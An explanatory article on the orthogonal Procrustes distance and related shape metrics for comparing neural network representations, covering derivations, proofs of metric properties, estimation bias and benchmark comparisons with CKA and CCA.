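# Orthogonal Procrustes distance and shape metrics for comparing neural network representations

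## What the orthogonal Procrustes distance measures and how it is computed

The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of neural network activations are after rotating or reflecting one to match the other as closely as possible. Researchers use it to examine whether two networks, or two layers of one network, organise the same inputs in the same way. The method comes from statistics and is more than half a century old. The main alternatives in machine learning are centred kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA).

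For each input, such as an image or a sentence, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, one activation per neuron. Recording the activations of a layer of n neurons on m inputs gives a matrix X with m rows and n columns, which is that layer's representation of the inputs. A second network, given the same inputs, yields a matrix Y. Row 5 of X corresponds to row 5 of Y because both come from the fifth input, but column 5 of X does not correspond to column 5 of Y. Training starts from random numbers, so the position where a given kind of neuron ends up is arbitrary.

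Simple subtraction is a poor way to measure how much two representations, X and Y, differ. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two representations that differ only in the order of their neurons. They are intuitively identical, but X − Y is almost never zero. A quantity carried by a single neuron in one network may also be spread across several neurons in another. The Procrustes distance first removes any such difference in axes and then measures the difference that remains.

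### Origins

The Procrustes problem is named after a villain who forced his victims to sleep on an iron bed, as Everson (1997) recounts in *Orthogonal, but not Orthonormal, Procrustes Problems*. In the legend, he stretched them or cut them down to fit the bed. The orthogonal version of the problem allows rotation and reflection but not stretching.

Peter Schönemann published the general solution in 1966. He worked in factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few underlying factors, and factor analysts used the method to match tables of factor loadings. Gower (1975), in *Generalized procrustes analysis*, extended the idea from two configurations of points to any number by translating, rotating, reflecting and scaling each one towards a common average. Crosilla recounts in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences* that the technique later became a popular method of shape analysis.

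In 1977 David Kendall defined the shape of a set of landmark points as what remains when you ignore their position, rotation and overall size. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) apply this definition to networks in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*. Each input is a landmark, and its activations are the landmark's coordinates in a space with one dimension per neuron. Unlike traditional shape theory, they also ignore reflections, because relabelling neurons can require one. For example, swapping two axes is a reflection that no rotation can reproduce.

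The method came to neural network research through work on language. In 2017, Samuel Smith and colleagues used it to align word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, across languages, and found that it outperformed CCA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, mentioned that result and derived the Procrustes solution in an appendix. Their main text promoted CKA, which became the popular choice, and their experiments did not include Procrustes. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, called it a classical but often overlooked measure and ran the tests that revived interest in it. In the same year, Williams and colleagues placed it in a wider family of distances that satisfy the axioms of a metric.

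### The computation

Write ‖X‖ for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two centred representations of equal width, the Procrustes distance is

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, taken over all orthogonal matrices Q.

An orthogonal matrix satisfies QᵀQ = I. Multiplying by it rotates or reflects the points and leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. There are infinitely many candidates for Q, but finding the best one takes no search. It takes a singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into an orthogonal matrix, a set of non-negative stretch factors (the singular values) and another orthogonal matrix. The steps are these:

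1. Centre each neuron by subtracting from every column its mean over the m inputs.
2. If overall scale should not count, divide each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm.
3. Form the n-by-n matrix YᵀX, whose entries are the inner products between each neuron of the second network and each neuron of the first.
4. Take its singular value decomposition, YᵀX = USVᵀ.
5. Set Q = UVᵀ. No rotation or reflection of Y lies closer to X than YQ.

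To see why this Q is the best, expand the square:

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖YQ‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so ‖YQ‖ equals ‖Y‖ whatever Q is. Only the last term depends on Q, and the task becomes one of making tr(XᵀYQ) as large as possible. Since XᵀY is the transpose of YᵀX, it equals VSUᵀ. A trace does not change when the factors inside it move round in a cycle, so

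tr(XᵀYQ) = tr(VSUᵀQ) = tr(SZ), where Z = UᵀQV.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is also orthogonal. Its columns have length 1, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The trace of SZ is the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of Z. No singular value is negative, so the sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1. This happens when Z is the identity matrix, which gives Q = UVᵀ.

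The peak value is the plain sum of the singular values, or nuclear norm, written ‖XᵀY‖∗. Putting it back into the expansion gives the squared distance:

d(X, Y)² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

The distance can therefore be computed from the sum of the singular values, without finding Q. Computing the alignment itself requires the factors in the right order. Williams and colleagues state the solution as UVᵀ for the decomposition of XᵀY, but their proof gives VUᵀ. UVᵀ is the solution for the decomposition of YᵀX when Y is the matrix being transformed. Ding and colleagues use other conventions, storing neurons in rows and reporting the squared distance.

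Computing the distance takes O(mn² + n³) time for m inputs and n neurons. The first term comes from forming YᵀX and the second from decomposing it. The first term is larger when there are more inputs than neurons.

When two layers have different widths, Williams and colleagues bring them to a common width, either by padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros or by reducing both with principal component analysis. Harvey and colleagues point out that the nuclear norm formula works without either step, because XᵀY has singular values even when it is not square. The formula gives the same result as zero-padding.

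A close relative, the angular shape distance, replaces the length of the remainder by an angle:

θ(X, Y) = arccos( ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) )

The angular distance θ is the smallest angle between X and any rotated or reflected copy of Y, treating each centred matrix as one long vector. Harvey and colleagues call it the Riemannian shape distance. The same Q minimises both θ and the Procrustes distance d. For matrices of unit norm, d² = 2 − 2 cos θ, so each distance determines the other, and d² runs from 0 to 2 as θ runs from 0 to 90 degrees.

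### What the distances ignore, and what they register

Both distances are invariant to translation because of the centring, and to rotation and reflection because of the minimisation over Q. The angular distance is also invariant to overall scale. The Procrustes distance is invariant to scale only with the optional division in step 2. Without it, the distance between a network and a copy with all activations doubled is ‖X‖.

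Both distances are greater than zero if one network's responses vary twice as much as the other's along some axis and match everywhere else. Researchers disagree about whether a measure should be sensitive to this kind of stretching. The next layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, and a suitable change to those weights can cancel any invertible linear change in the activations, including stretching, so that the network's output stays the same. By this reasoning, a good measure would ignore all invertible linear changes, as CCA does.

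Kornblith and colleagues give several reasons against using a measure that ignores every invertible linear change. They prove that if two representations both have rank equal to the number of inputs, such a measure must give them the same score against any third. It is therefore typically useless for layers with at least as many neurons as inputs. Stretching the inputs also changes what a network learns, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns faster along directions in which the inputs vary strongly. A rotation has no such effect in the linear case. In networks whose random starting weights favour no direction, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of training paths unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues also observe that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, the directions of greatest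 variation. The amount of variation along each direction is thus a reproducible product of training, and a measure that ignores it loses information.

The theorem is a decisive argument against CCA for very wide layers. The other reasons show that stretching matters to how networks learn, but not that it matters to what a trained network can do. CCA is still defensible for someone who only wants to know whether a later layer could recover the same information.

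Ignoring rotation also discards information about individual neurons. The distance is zero between a representation in which each neuron responds to one recognisable feature and a rotated version in which every neuron mixes several features. For questions about individual neurons, Williams and colleagues describe a stricter distance that allows only reordering of the neurons.

### The formulas for CKA and CCA

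Linear CKA, the usual form, is a similarity score between 0 and 1:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA equals the cosine of the angle between the two kernel matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the inner products between a network's centred responses to each pair of inputs. Like the angular shape distance, it ignores translation, rotation, reflection and overall scale. It needs no matrix decomposition. CKA remains in use, and *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on why online reinforcement learning forgets less, gives the same formula in kernel form.

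CKA differs from Procrustes in its numerator, which has a squared Frobenius norm in place of a nuclear norm. Kornblith and colleagues show that the Frobenius norm of YᵀX is also the solution to a maximisation problem, the largest value of tr(YᵀXW) over all matrices W with Frobenius norm 1. An orthogonal matrix must weight every direction equally, but W can weight them differently, and the best W puts most of its weight on the directions that the two networks share most strongly.

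CCA looks for a direction in each representation such that the responses along the two correlate as highly as possible, then for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … that it finds are the canonical correlations. For representations of full rank, let A = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and B = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2). These are whitened versions of the data, with the same amount of variation in every direction. Then

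mean canonical correlation = ‖AᵀB‖∗ / p,

where p is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. This measure ignores every invertible linear change of the neurons, stretching included. The nuclear norm in the formula is no coincidence, since CCA amounts to solving the Procrustes problem after whitening, as Williams and colleagues prove. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain mean by a weighted one, Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. The weight αᵢ adds up the absolute inner products between the i-th canonical variable of X and the neurons of X, so that directions accounting for more of the activity count for more.

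### A worked example

The three measures differ most clearly when representations share all their singular vectors and differ only in their singular values. The representations then vary along the same axes but by different amounts, and Q can be the identity. Ding and colleagues use this simplified case to explain the differences between the measures. The numbers below are for three centred matrices of unit norm that fit this case.

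X has one singular value of 0.8 and nine of 0.2. Squaring these gives the share of variance in each direction, which is 64% for the first and 4% for each of the others. Y keeps only the first direction, rescaled to a singular value of 1, and drops the other nine, which held 36% of X's variance. Z has the same ten directions as X, each with a singular value of 0.316.

| Pair | Squared Procrustes distance | Angular shape distance | Linear CKA | Mean canonical correlation |
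|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.40 | 36.9° | 0.983 | 1 |
| X and Z | 0.356 | 34.7° | 0.486 | 1 |

For matrices of this kind, the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between singular values. For X and Y, it is (0.8 − 1)² + 9 × 0.2² = 0.40. CKA instead multiplies squared singular values together. For X and Y, its numerator is 0.8² × 1² = 0.64 and its denominator is √(0.8⁴ + 9 × 0.2⁴) = 0.651, which gives a ratio of 0.983. The nine directions missing from Y barely affect this result because they contribute only the fourth powers of their singular values, 0.0016 each. CCA ignores the singular values. X and Z span the same ten directions, so all ten canonical correlations equal 1. Y has only one direction left, which X shares, so their only canonical correlation is also 1.

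Deleting nine out of ten directions from the representation barely changes the CKA score, while evening out the directions' strengths halves it. The Procrustes distance is similar for the two changes, and neither affects CCA.

When X is compared with itself, the strongest direction contributes one tenth of the mean canonical correlation, 64% of the nuclear norm in the Procrustes formula, and 97% of the numerator of CKA. Procrustes is between the other two in how much weight it gives this direction, but it still gives little weight to weak ones. Losing a direction with singular value 0.02 would add only 0.0004 to the squared distance.

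The table lists squared distances because they are easy to check by hand, but only their square roots obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The squared distance from Y to Z is 1.368, while the two squared steps through X add up to only 0.756. After taking square roots, the direct distance is 1.169 and the route through X is 1.229.

The same weighting applies to real networks, whose singular vectors differ. Kornblith and colleagues write the numerator of CKA as a sum over all pairs of left singular vectors, one from each network. Each term is the squared overlap of the two vectors multiplied by both squared singular values. Removing those multipliers gives, up to a constant, the mean squared canonical correlation. They regard the weighting as a merit because they think directions with little variance matter less. Ding and colleagues regard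 it as a defect because it leaves CKA insensitive to meaningful differences in the smaller singular values. They also criticise CCA because it may give too much weight to noise from random initialisation, which particularly affects unimportant directions. The two groups disagree about how much usable information the weaker directions of a trained network hold, which cannot be determined from the algebra.

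## What has been proved about shape metrics

Proofs can establish whether the Procrustes distance is a metric and what a small value guarantees. A distance is a metric if it is symmetric, is zero only between equivalent items and obeys the triangle inequality. Many methods for clustering and nearest-neighbour search rely on these properties. The triangle inequality ensures that two networks close to a third cannot be far from each other.

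### Two propositions

Williams and colleagues prove that minimising over a group of orthogonal matrices always produces a metric. A group contains the identity matrix, the inverse of each member and the product of any two members. Their first proposition concerns lengths. For any such group,

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YT‖, taken over all T in the group,

is a metric. Their second proposition gives the same result for angles between matrices of unit Frobenius norm:

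θ(X, Y) = min arccos tr(XᵀYT), taken over all T in the group.

Both distances are zero exactly when some T in the group turns Y into X, and pairs related in this way count as equivalent.

The triangle inequality takes two lines to prove. Let T₁ be the member of the group that best fits a third representation Z to X, and T₂ the member that best fits Y to Z. Then

d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YT₂T₁‖ ≤ ‖X − ZT₁‖ + ‖ZT₁ − YT₂T₁‖

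= ‖X − ZT₁‖ + ‖Z − YT₂‖ = d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y)

The first step depends on the group property. Because T₂T₁ belongs to the group, it is one of the candidates for aligning Y with X, and the best candidate does at least as well. The next step is the ordinary triangle inequality for matrices. In the second line, T₁ drops out of the last term because it preserves length. Symmetry follows from the same two properties, since the inverse of the best alignment in one direction is the best alignment in the other.

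Linear regression allows every linear map, including maps that stretch or have no inverse, and it is not symmetric. In the worked example above, X predicts Y perfectly because Y is a rescaled copy of X's strongest direction, but predicting X from Y leaves 36% of X's variance unexplained.

### The family

The strictest member of the family allows only permutations, which reorder the neurons. Finding the best reordering is a linear assignment problem, which takes about as long to solve as the Procrustes computation. On the same data, the permutation distance is never smaller than the Procrustes distance, because every permutation is also an orthogonal transformation. Khosla and Williams (2023) relaxed the one-to-one pairing to a soft matching, in which one neuron can correspond in part to several others, so that networks of different widths can be compared neuron by neuron.

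Allowing all rotations and reflections gives the Procrustes and angular shape distances. To reach CCA, Williams and colleagues add a preprocessing step, partial whitening, which evens out the strengths of the directions by an amount that depends on a parameter α between 0 and 1. For a centred X,

X_α = X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2))

This partial whitening changes each singular value s to αs + (1 − α). At α = 1 the singular values stay the same, which gives the ordinary Procrustes or angular distance. At α = 0 every singular value becomes 1, and the angular distance is the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation, a version of CCA that obeys the triangle inequality. Some regularisation (α > 0) is usually necessary in practice because full whitening divides by singular values that may be close to zero.

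The supplement to the same paper uses a different formula, X((1 − α)XᵀX + αI)^(−1/2). The two formulas agree at α = 0 and α = 1 but not in between. At α = 0.5, singular values of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.9 and 0.6 under the first formula, and 0.88 and 0.28 under the second. A reported α therefore means little without the formula used.

Convolutional layers need separate treatment. For each image, such a layer produces an h-by-w grid of activations with c channels, each holding one filter's output at every position. Flattening the grid into one row of hwc neurons lets the alignment mix positions freely. Under the resulting metric, a set of images is equivalent to the same images with their pixels scrambled, as Williams and colleagues demonstrate with handwritten digits. Their alternative allows any orthogonal transformation of the channels but only circular shifts of the grid. The best shifts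 were usually close to zero, so in practice they omit the shifts and treat each position in each image as a separate input. For m images, they can then apply the ordinary Procrustes procedure to a matrix with mhw rows and c columns. For a 32-by-32 grid with 128 channels, this means decomposing a 128-by-128 matrix instead of one with 131,072 rows and columns.

Duong and colleagues (2023) extended shape metrics to noisy networks, whose responses to the same input vary between runs. The extended metrics compare the structure of the noise as well as the average responses.

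### Squared scores and the triangle inequality

Ding and colleagues report the squared Procrustes distance, which is not a metric, as the worked example showed. This does not affect their results, because they evaluate measures by rank correlation and squaring non-negative numbers does not change their order. Their formula also contains a misprint. It uses the nuclear norm of AᵀB, but because they store neurons in rows, it should use the nuclear norm of ABᵀ.

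Half of the squared distance between matrices of unit norm is 1 − cos θ, and this score violates the triangle inequality in real data. Williams and colleagues tested it on recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, which form 1,128 pairs. For 17 of those pairs, the score between the two regions was larger than the sum of their scores with some third region. In the first layer of a collection of image networks, the inequality failed for 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs.

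Violations are most likely among similar networks. For a small angle, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so doubling the angle quadruples the score. If three networks are evenly spaced along a line, the score between the outer two is therefore about twice the sum of their scores with the middle one. A large collection also contains more third networks that could produce a violation, which may explain part of the gap between the two rates. The choice of score also affected later analysis. Williams and colleagues built clustering trees for the brain regions from 1 − cos θ and from θ, and the resulting trees were only about 85% similar.

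Taking the arccosine of the score gives a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, and the same is true for CKA. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two kernel matrices, so its arccosine is that angle, and angles obey the triangle inequality. Being a metric is therefore an advantage of the Procrustes distance over CKA as researchers usually report it, but not over the arccosine of CKA.

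### The same distance between kernel matrices

Procrustes seems to work quite differently from CKA, since it aligns neurons while CKA compares kernel matrices. Harvey and colleagues prove that the Procrustes distance is also a distance between kernel matrices. Write K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ for centred X and Y. The Procrustes distance between X and Y equals the Bures distance between K and L, a quantity from quantum information theory whose square is

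tr K + tr L − 2 tr[(K^(1/2) L K^(1/2))^(1/2)]

Each term matches the corresponding term in the nuclear norm formula. The trace of K is ‖X‖², and the trace of L is ‖Y‖². The matrices X and K^(1/2) have the same kernel matrix, so once they have equal width, they differ only by an orthogonal transformation. Such a transformation does not change singular values, so the last trace is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY.

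The distance therefore depends only on how similarly each network responds to each pair of inputs. Kernel matrices are m by m however many neurons a network has, so the equality also proves that the nuclear norm formula gives a metric for networks of unequal width, a case that classical shape theory does not usually cover. The equality also connects the distance to optimal transport, because the Bures distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance between two centred normal distributions with covariances K and L. The 2-Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

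### How loosely CKA constrains the distance

Both CKA and cos θ are similarity scores between 0 and 1 for the same pair of kernel matrices, so one might expect them to agree closely. Harvey and colleagues derive bounds that show how far they can differ. If K has rank r and L has rank s, then

CKA / √(rs) ≤ cos² θ ≤ min(r, s) × CKA

When both ranks are 1, the bounds meet and cos² θ equals CKA. The bounds loosen quickly as the ranks grow. With ranks of 10 and a CKA of 0.5, the lower bound on cos θ is 0.22 and the upper bound exceeds 1, so the angle could be anywhere from 0 to 77 degrees. Trained layers often have ranks in the hundreds, for which the bounds place almost no limit on the angle.

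A tighter pair of bounds holds if the square roots of the kernel matrices replace the matrices themselves in the CKA formula. Calling the resulting score c,

1 − cos θ ≤ 1 − c ≤ sin θ

These bounds do not depend on rank. Taking square roots reduces the weight of the strongest directions, and c equals cos θ whenever the two kernel matrices share their eigenvectors. Researchers report the ordinary CKA score rather than c. In simulations with random matrices, Harvey and colleagues found that the ordinary score differed from cos θ by a factor of two to three, so a published CKA value cannot be converted into a Procrustes distance, even approximately.

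CKA amounts to measuring straight-line distance between normalised kernel matrices. Extrapolating along such a line can produce a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which no representation's kernel matrix can have. This can matter when someone trains a network to increase its CKA score, but it matters less when they only compare finished networks. This is not an argument that the Bures geometry is better in general.

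### What a small distance guarantees about linear readouts

A linear readout predicts a target, such as the size of an object in each image, from a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that, under certain conditions, if two representations have a small Procrustes distance, their best linear readouts give similar predictions on average.

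Let z be a target with one number per input. The best weights w maximise

zᵀXw / m − ½ wᵀGw, with G = aXᵀX/m + bI

The first term rewards agreement with the target. In the penalty, a discourages large outputs and b discourages large weights. Setting a = 1 gives ridge regression, a standard form of regularised linear regression. The best readout is Xw = K̃z, where K̃ = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/m is the kernel matrix of the rescaled representation X̃ = XG^(−1/2)/√m. Define Ỹ and L̃ in the same way for the second network. For random targets whose values are uncorrelated across inputs and have variance 1, the mean squared difference between the two readouts is

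E = ‖K̃ − L̃‖²

This framework includes CKA and CCA. The average inner product between the two readouts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, equals linear CKA when the penalty applies only to the weights. When the penalty applies only to the outputs, this scaled average equals the mean squared canonical correlation.

The Procrustes distance does not equal an average of this kind, but it bounds one. Let P be the Procrustes distance between X̃ and Ỹ, scaled so that K̃ and L̃ both have trace 1. Then

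P⁴ / R ≤ E ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / R

Here R is the participation ratio of K̃ − L̃, the square of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It measures how many dimensions the two kernel matrices differ along, and it is at least 2 when their traces are equal.

If P is 0.1 and R is 2, the mean squared difference between the readouts is at most (0.04 − 0.0001)/2, or about 0.02, out of a possible 2. The reverse bound depends heavily on R. If E is 0.02 and R is 2, the squared Procrustes distance is at most 0.2. If R is 200, the bound rises to 2, which gives no information because 2 is the largest possible value. Many small differences spread over many dimensions can add up to a large Procrustes distance while hardly changing the average readout.

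For the ordinary Procrustes distance on normalised data, the result covers readouts with a penalty on the weights alone. Ridge regression corresponds to the distance after partial whitening. The guarantee bounds the absolute difference between readouts, not the difference relative to their size. With a trace of 1, a representation spread evenly over 100 dimensions has readouts with a mean squared size of only 0.01, so a bound of 0.02 on their difference does not show that they are similar. Because the result averages over random targets, two networks with a small distance between them may still differ on the one task a researcher cares about.

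### Bias from too few inputs

These theorems take the matrices X and Y as given. In practice, the matrices come from a sample of inputs, and the aim is usually to estimate the distance over all the inputs a network might receive. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the standard estimate makes dissimilar networks look too similar. With many neurons and few inputs, the best Q fits chance correlations in the sample.

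The error in a shape distance estimated from a finite sample of inputs has a proven upper bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so halving the bound takes four times as many. In at least one constructed case, the error falls no faster than this. For two unrelated networks, whose true angle is 90 degrees, the theoretical formula gives an estimated cosine of about 0.85√(n/m), where n is the number of neurons and m the number of inputs. With 100 neurons, the estimated angle would be 74 degrees for 1,000 inputs and 82 degrees for 4,000. The effect of width is less certain. In the worst case, doubling the number of neurons requires at least twice as many inputs, and four times as many are roughly enough.

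Metrics that allow more flexible alignments need more inputs to estimate. When Williams and colleagues compared two convolutional networks, the flattened distance was still rising after all 10,000 test images, while the convolutional distance leveled off sooner.

Pospisil and colleagues propose a correction that targets the nuclear norm, the source of the bias. They compute unbiased estimates of sums of even powers of the singular values, then combine these estimates in a polynomial that approximates the sum of the singular values. The user sets a limit on the remaining bias, and lowering that limit increases the variance.

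The correction was tested on groups of 40 neurons from mouse visual cortex. When the data were arranged so that the true cosine was 0, the correction recovered that value, while the standard estimate was too high. When the true cosine was 1, the standard estimate was more accurate. For the real comparison between groups, the confidence interval covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1 with 400 images, and narrowed to roughly 0.25 to 0.75 with about 2,800.

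Artificial networks are easier to study because researchers can usually run more inputs through them. But Pospisil and colleagues found the same bias in two image classifiers when the samples were small. Its size depended on how quickly variance declined from the strongest direction to the weakest. Researchers who compare many networks on too few inputs could therefore mistake differences in dimensionality for differences in shape.

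### Flat and rolled sheets

The Procrustes distance compares how representations sit in activation space, not distances measured along their surfaces, and using more inputs does not remove this limit. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) illustrates this with a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up. Lengths and angles measured along the sheet are the same in both cases, but no rotation turns one shape into the other.

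They prove that the discrepancy can be as large as the measure allows. Take a flat strip of length 2πk and width 2, and wind an identical strip k times around a cylinder of radius 1. Their calculation gives

cos² θ = 4 / (k²π² + 1)

The angular shape distance is 53 degrees for one turn and 83 degrees for five, and it approaches 90 as k grows. After the first turn the strip overlaps itself, so different inputs share the same activations and the two representations differ in more than curvature. This doesn't affect the one-turn result. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note that a tightly rolled spiral would avoid the overlap but make the algebra harder.

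The reverse can happen too. Stretching and squeezing a flat sheet at a very fine scale greatly changes distances along it but barely moves any point. As the scale shrinks, the Procrustes distance approaches zero, while metric similarity analysis, the paper's measure of the difference in surface geometry, approaches its maximum.

Whether this is a defect depends on the question being studied. A linear readout can recover position along the strip exactly from the flat version but not from the rolled one, so the two representations are different for a study of linear readouts. In a study of how a network bends and stretches its inputs, the Procrustes distance can overstate or understate the difference between representations. Metric similarity analysis is designed for such studies, but it needs a well-characterised surface of inputs and either the network's derivatives or a model fitted to its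 activations. Inputs to image models vary in many unknown ways, so the analysis is limited to low-dimensional slices of them, whereas the Procrustes distance needs only the recorded activations.

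## How the distance performs in controlled tests

The proofs don't show whether a Procrustes distance measures the differences researchers care about. To test this, researchers need networks whose similarity they can establish in another way, such as from the networks' behaviour, their training or the known structure of their inputs. Which measure performs best depends on which of these they use.

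### Random seeds and deleted components

Ding and colleagues started from the intuitions that networks differing only in their random starting weights should be close together, and that a representation should be far from a copy that has lost useful information. They tested both ideas on a 12-layer version of BERT, a 2018 language model, with 768 neurons per layer.

The first test used five pairs of BERT models pretrained from different random seeds and compared each layer of one model with every layer of both. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model, so changing the seed increased the distance more than even large changes in depth did. CKA did much better, with layer 7 closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes fell in between, with depth affecting the distance more than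 seed once layers were four or five apart.

In the second test, the researchers deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, until the distance between the reduced layer and the original exceeded the average distance between models with different seeds. They also trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to judge the sentiment of film reviews. For the last layer, its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%. PWCCA crossed the threshold when about 55% of the components were gone and accuracy was 75%. Procrustes crossed it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and CKA at 97%, with accuracy at 63%.

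This threshold depends on how strongly a measure responds to seeds as well as to deletion. PWCCA crossed it first, even though its strong response to seeds made its threshold high. CKA responds less to seeds relative to depth but still crossed last, which makes its insensitivity to deletion more striking.

### Distance and differences in function

A change of seed sometimes alters what a network can do, in which case a good measure should register it. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the intuitions with a benchmark based on measured function:

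1. Collect a set of representations that differ in seed, depth or some other respect.
2. Take as the reference A the representation with the highest accuracy f on some task.
3. For every representation B in the set, compute the distance d(A, B) and the difference in function |f(A) − f(B)|.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the differences in function.

The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists have the same order and near 0 when their orders are unrelated.

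| What varies | Function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer depth | Probing accuracy, QNLI | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed and layer depth | Probing accuracy, SST-2 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probing accuracy, SST-2 | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
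| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The depth tests use all 12 layers of ten BERT models. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and SST-2 is the set of film reviews. The deletion test uses 14 deletion levels in each model, and its figures are averages over five layers.

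The HANS test uses 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies perform similarly on ordinary examples, but their accuracy ranges from 0 to nearly 60% on HANS sentence pairs that share many words even though the second does not follow from the first. Ding and colleagues computed the distances only from activations on ordinary examples, so the distances carried information about failures on a kind of input not used to compute them.

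The last two rows show results for a challenge set of 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. All three measures nearly fail here, possibly because accuracy varies less than on HANS.

Procrustes ranks first in only one of the six rows, the antonym test, and second in the other five. The argument for it is its consistency. It is never more than 0.051 behind the best measure, while CKA is behind by up to 0.119 and PWCCA by up to 0.113. It also has the highest average, 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA.

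The results vary widely between layers, which the averages don't show. On HANS, CKA is slightly ahead of Procrustes in layers 6 and 7, but in layer 12 it drops to 0.192, compared with 0.465 for Procrustes and 0.574 for PWCCA. The differences between the measures are statistically significant in layers 8 to 12, but only sometimes in earlier layers. Ding and colleagues did not test significance for the depth and deletion results, because many of those representations share a seed and are not independent.

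For images, the benchmark uses small classifiers with 14 layers, and Procrustes and CKA are practically tied. When depth varies, CKA is ahead by 0.022 or less on Spearman's correlation, and Procrustes is ahead by a similar margin on Kendall's, another rank correlation. On images with 19 kinds of corruption, the average correlations are only 0.060 for Procrustes and 0.057 for CKA. (These figures come from the paper's appendix, since its summary table has two columns swapped.)

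Ding and colleagues compare each representation only with the most accurate one, because a poor reference may be far from the good representations and even further from other poor ones that make different mistakes. This is reasonable, but in a set of 120 representations it tests only 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs, so the results do not show whether the distance between two mediocre networks means anything. Accuracy is also a crude target, because two networks can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. A measure that registers those different mistakes will have a lower correlation.

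Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few functions and kinds of variation. The models they used are also old and small, and none is a generative language model of the kind now in wide use.

Later tests have partly filled these gaps. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a test in which Procrustes and CKA followed functional similarity more closely than CCA measures did. The largest comparison is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 measures and six tests. It covers networks for graphs, language and images, including the generative language model SmolLM2-1.7B.

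Two of the ReSi tests check whether the distance between networks' representations correlates with differences in their behavior. Both compare every pair among ten networks that differ only in their training seed. On graph networks, Procrustes distance had a significant positive correlation with the difference in accuracy in only one of ten combinations of dataset and architecture, and with the difference in output probabilities in four of ten. Output probabilities give more detail than accuracy because they show when two equally accurate networks disagree about particular inputs. Even so, predicting how networks trained the same way will differ remains hard, as it was in the BERT challenge set.

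### Recognising how a network was trained

Three of the other ReSi tests compare groups of networks that were deliberately trained differently. The networks are trained on partly random labels in one test, on data with a shortcut in another, such as a coloured dot that reveals an image's class, and on data with varying amounts of noise or other alteration in the third. Networks in the same group differ only in their seeds, so a good measure should rate them as more similar to each other than to networks in other groups. The sixth test checks whether measured similarity falls as layers get further apart.

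Klabunde and colleagues give example results for GraphSAGE on graphs, BERT on language and ResNet18 on images. Scores for the three group tests are areas under a precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation, and the other scores are Spearman correlations. Higher is better for both.

| Test | Graphs: Procrustes | Graphs: CKA | Language: Procrustes | Language: CKA | Images: Procrustes | Images: CKA |
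|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.28 | 0.27 | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Output difference | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Random labels | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Layer order | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

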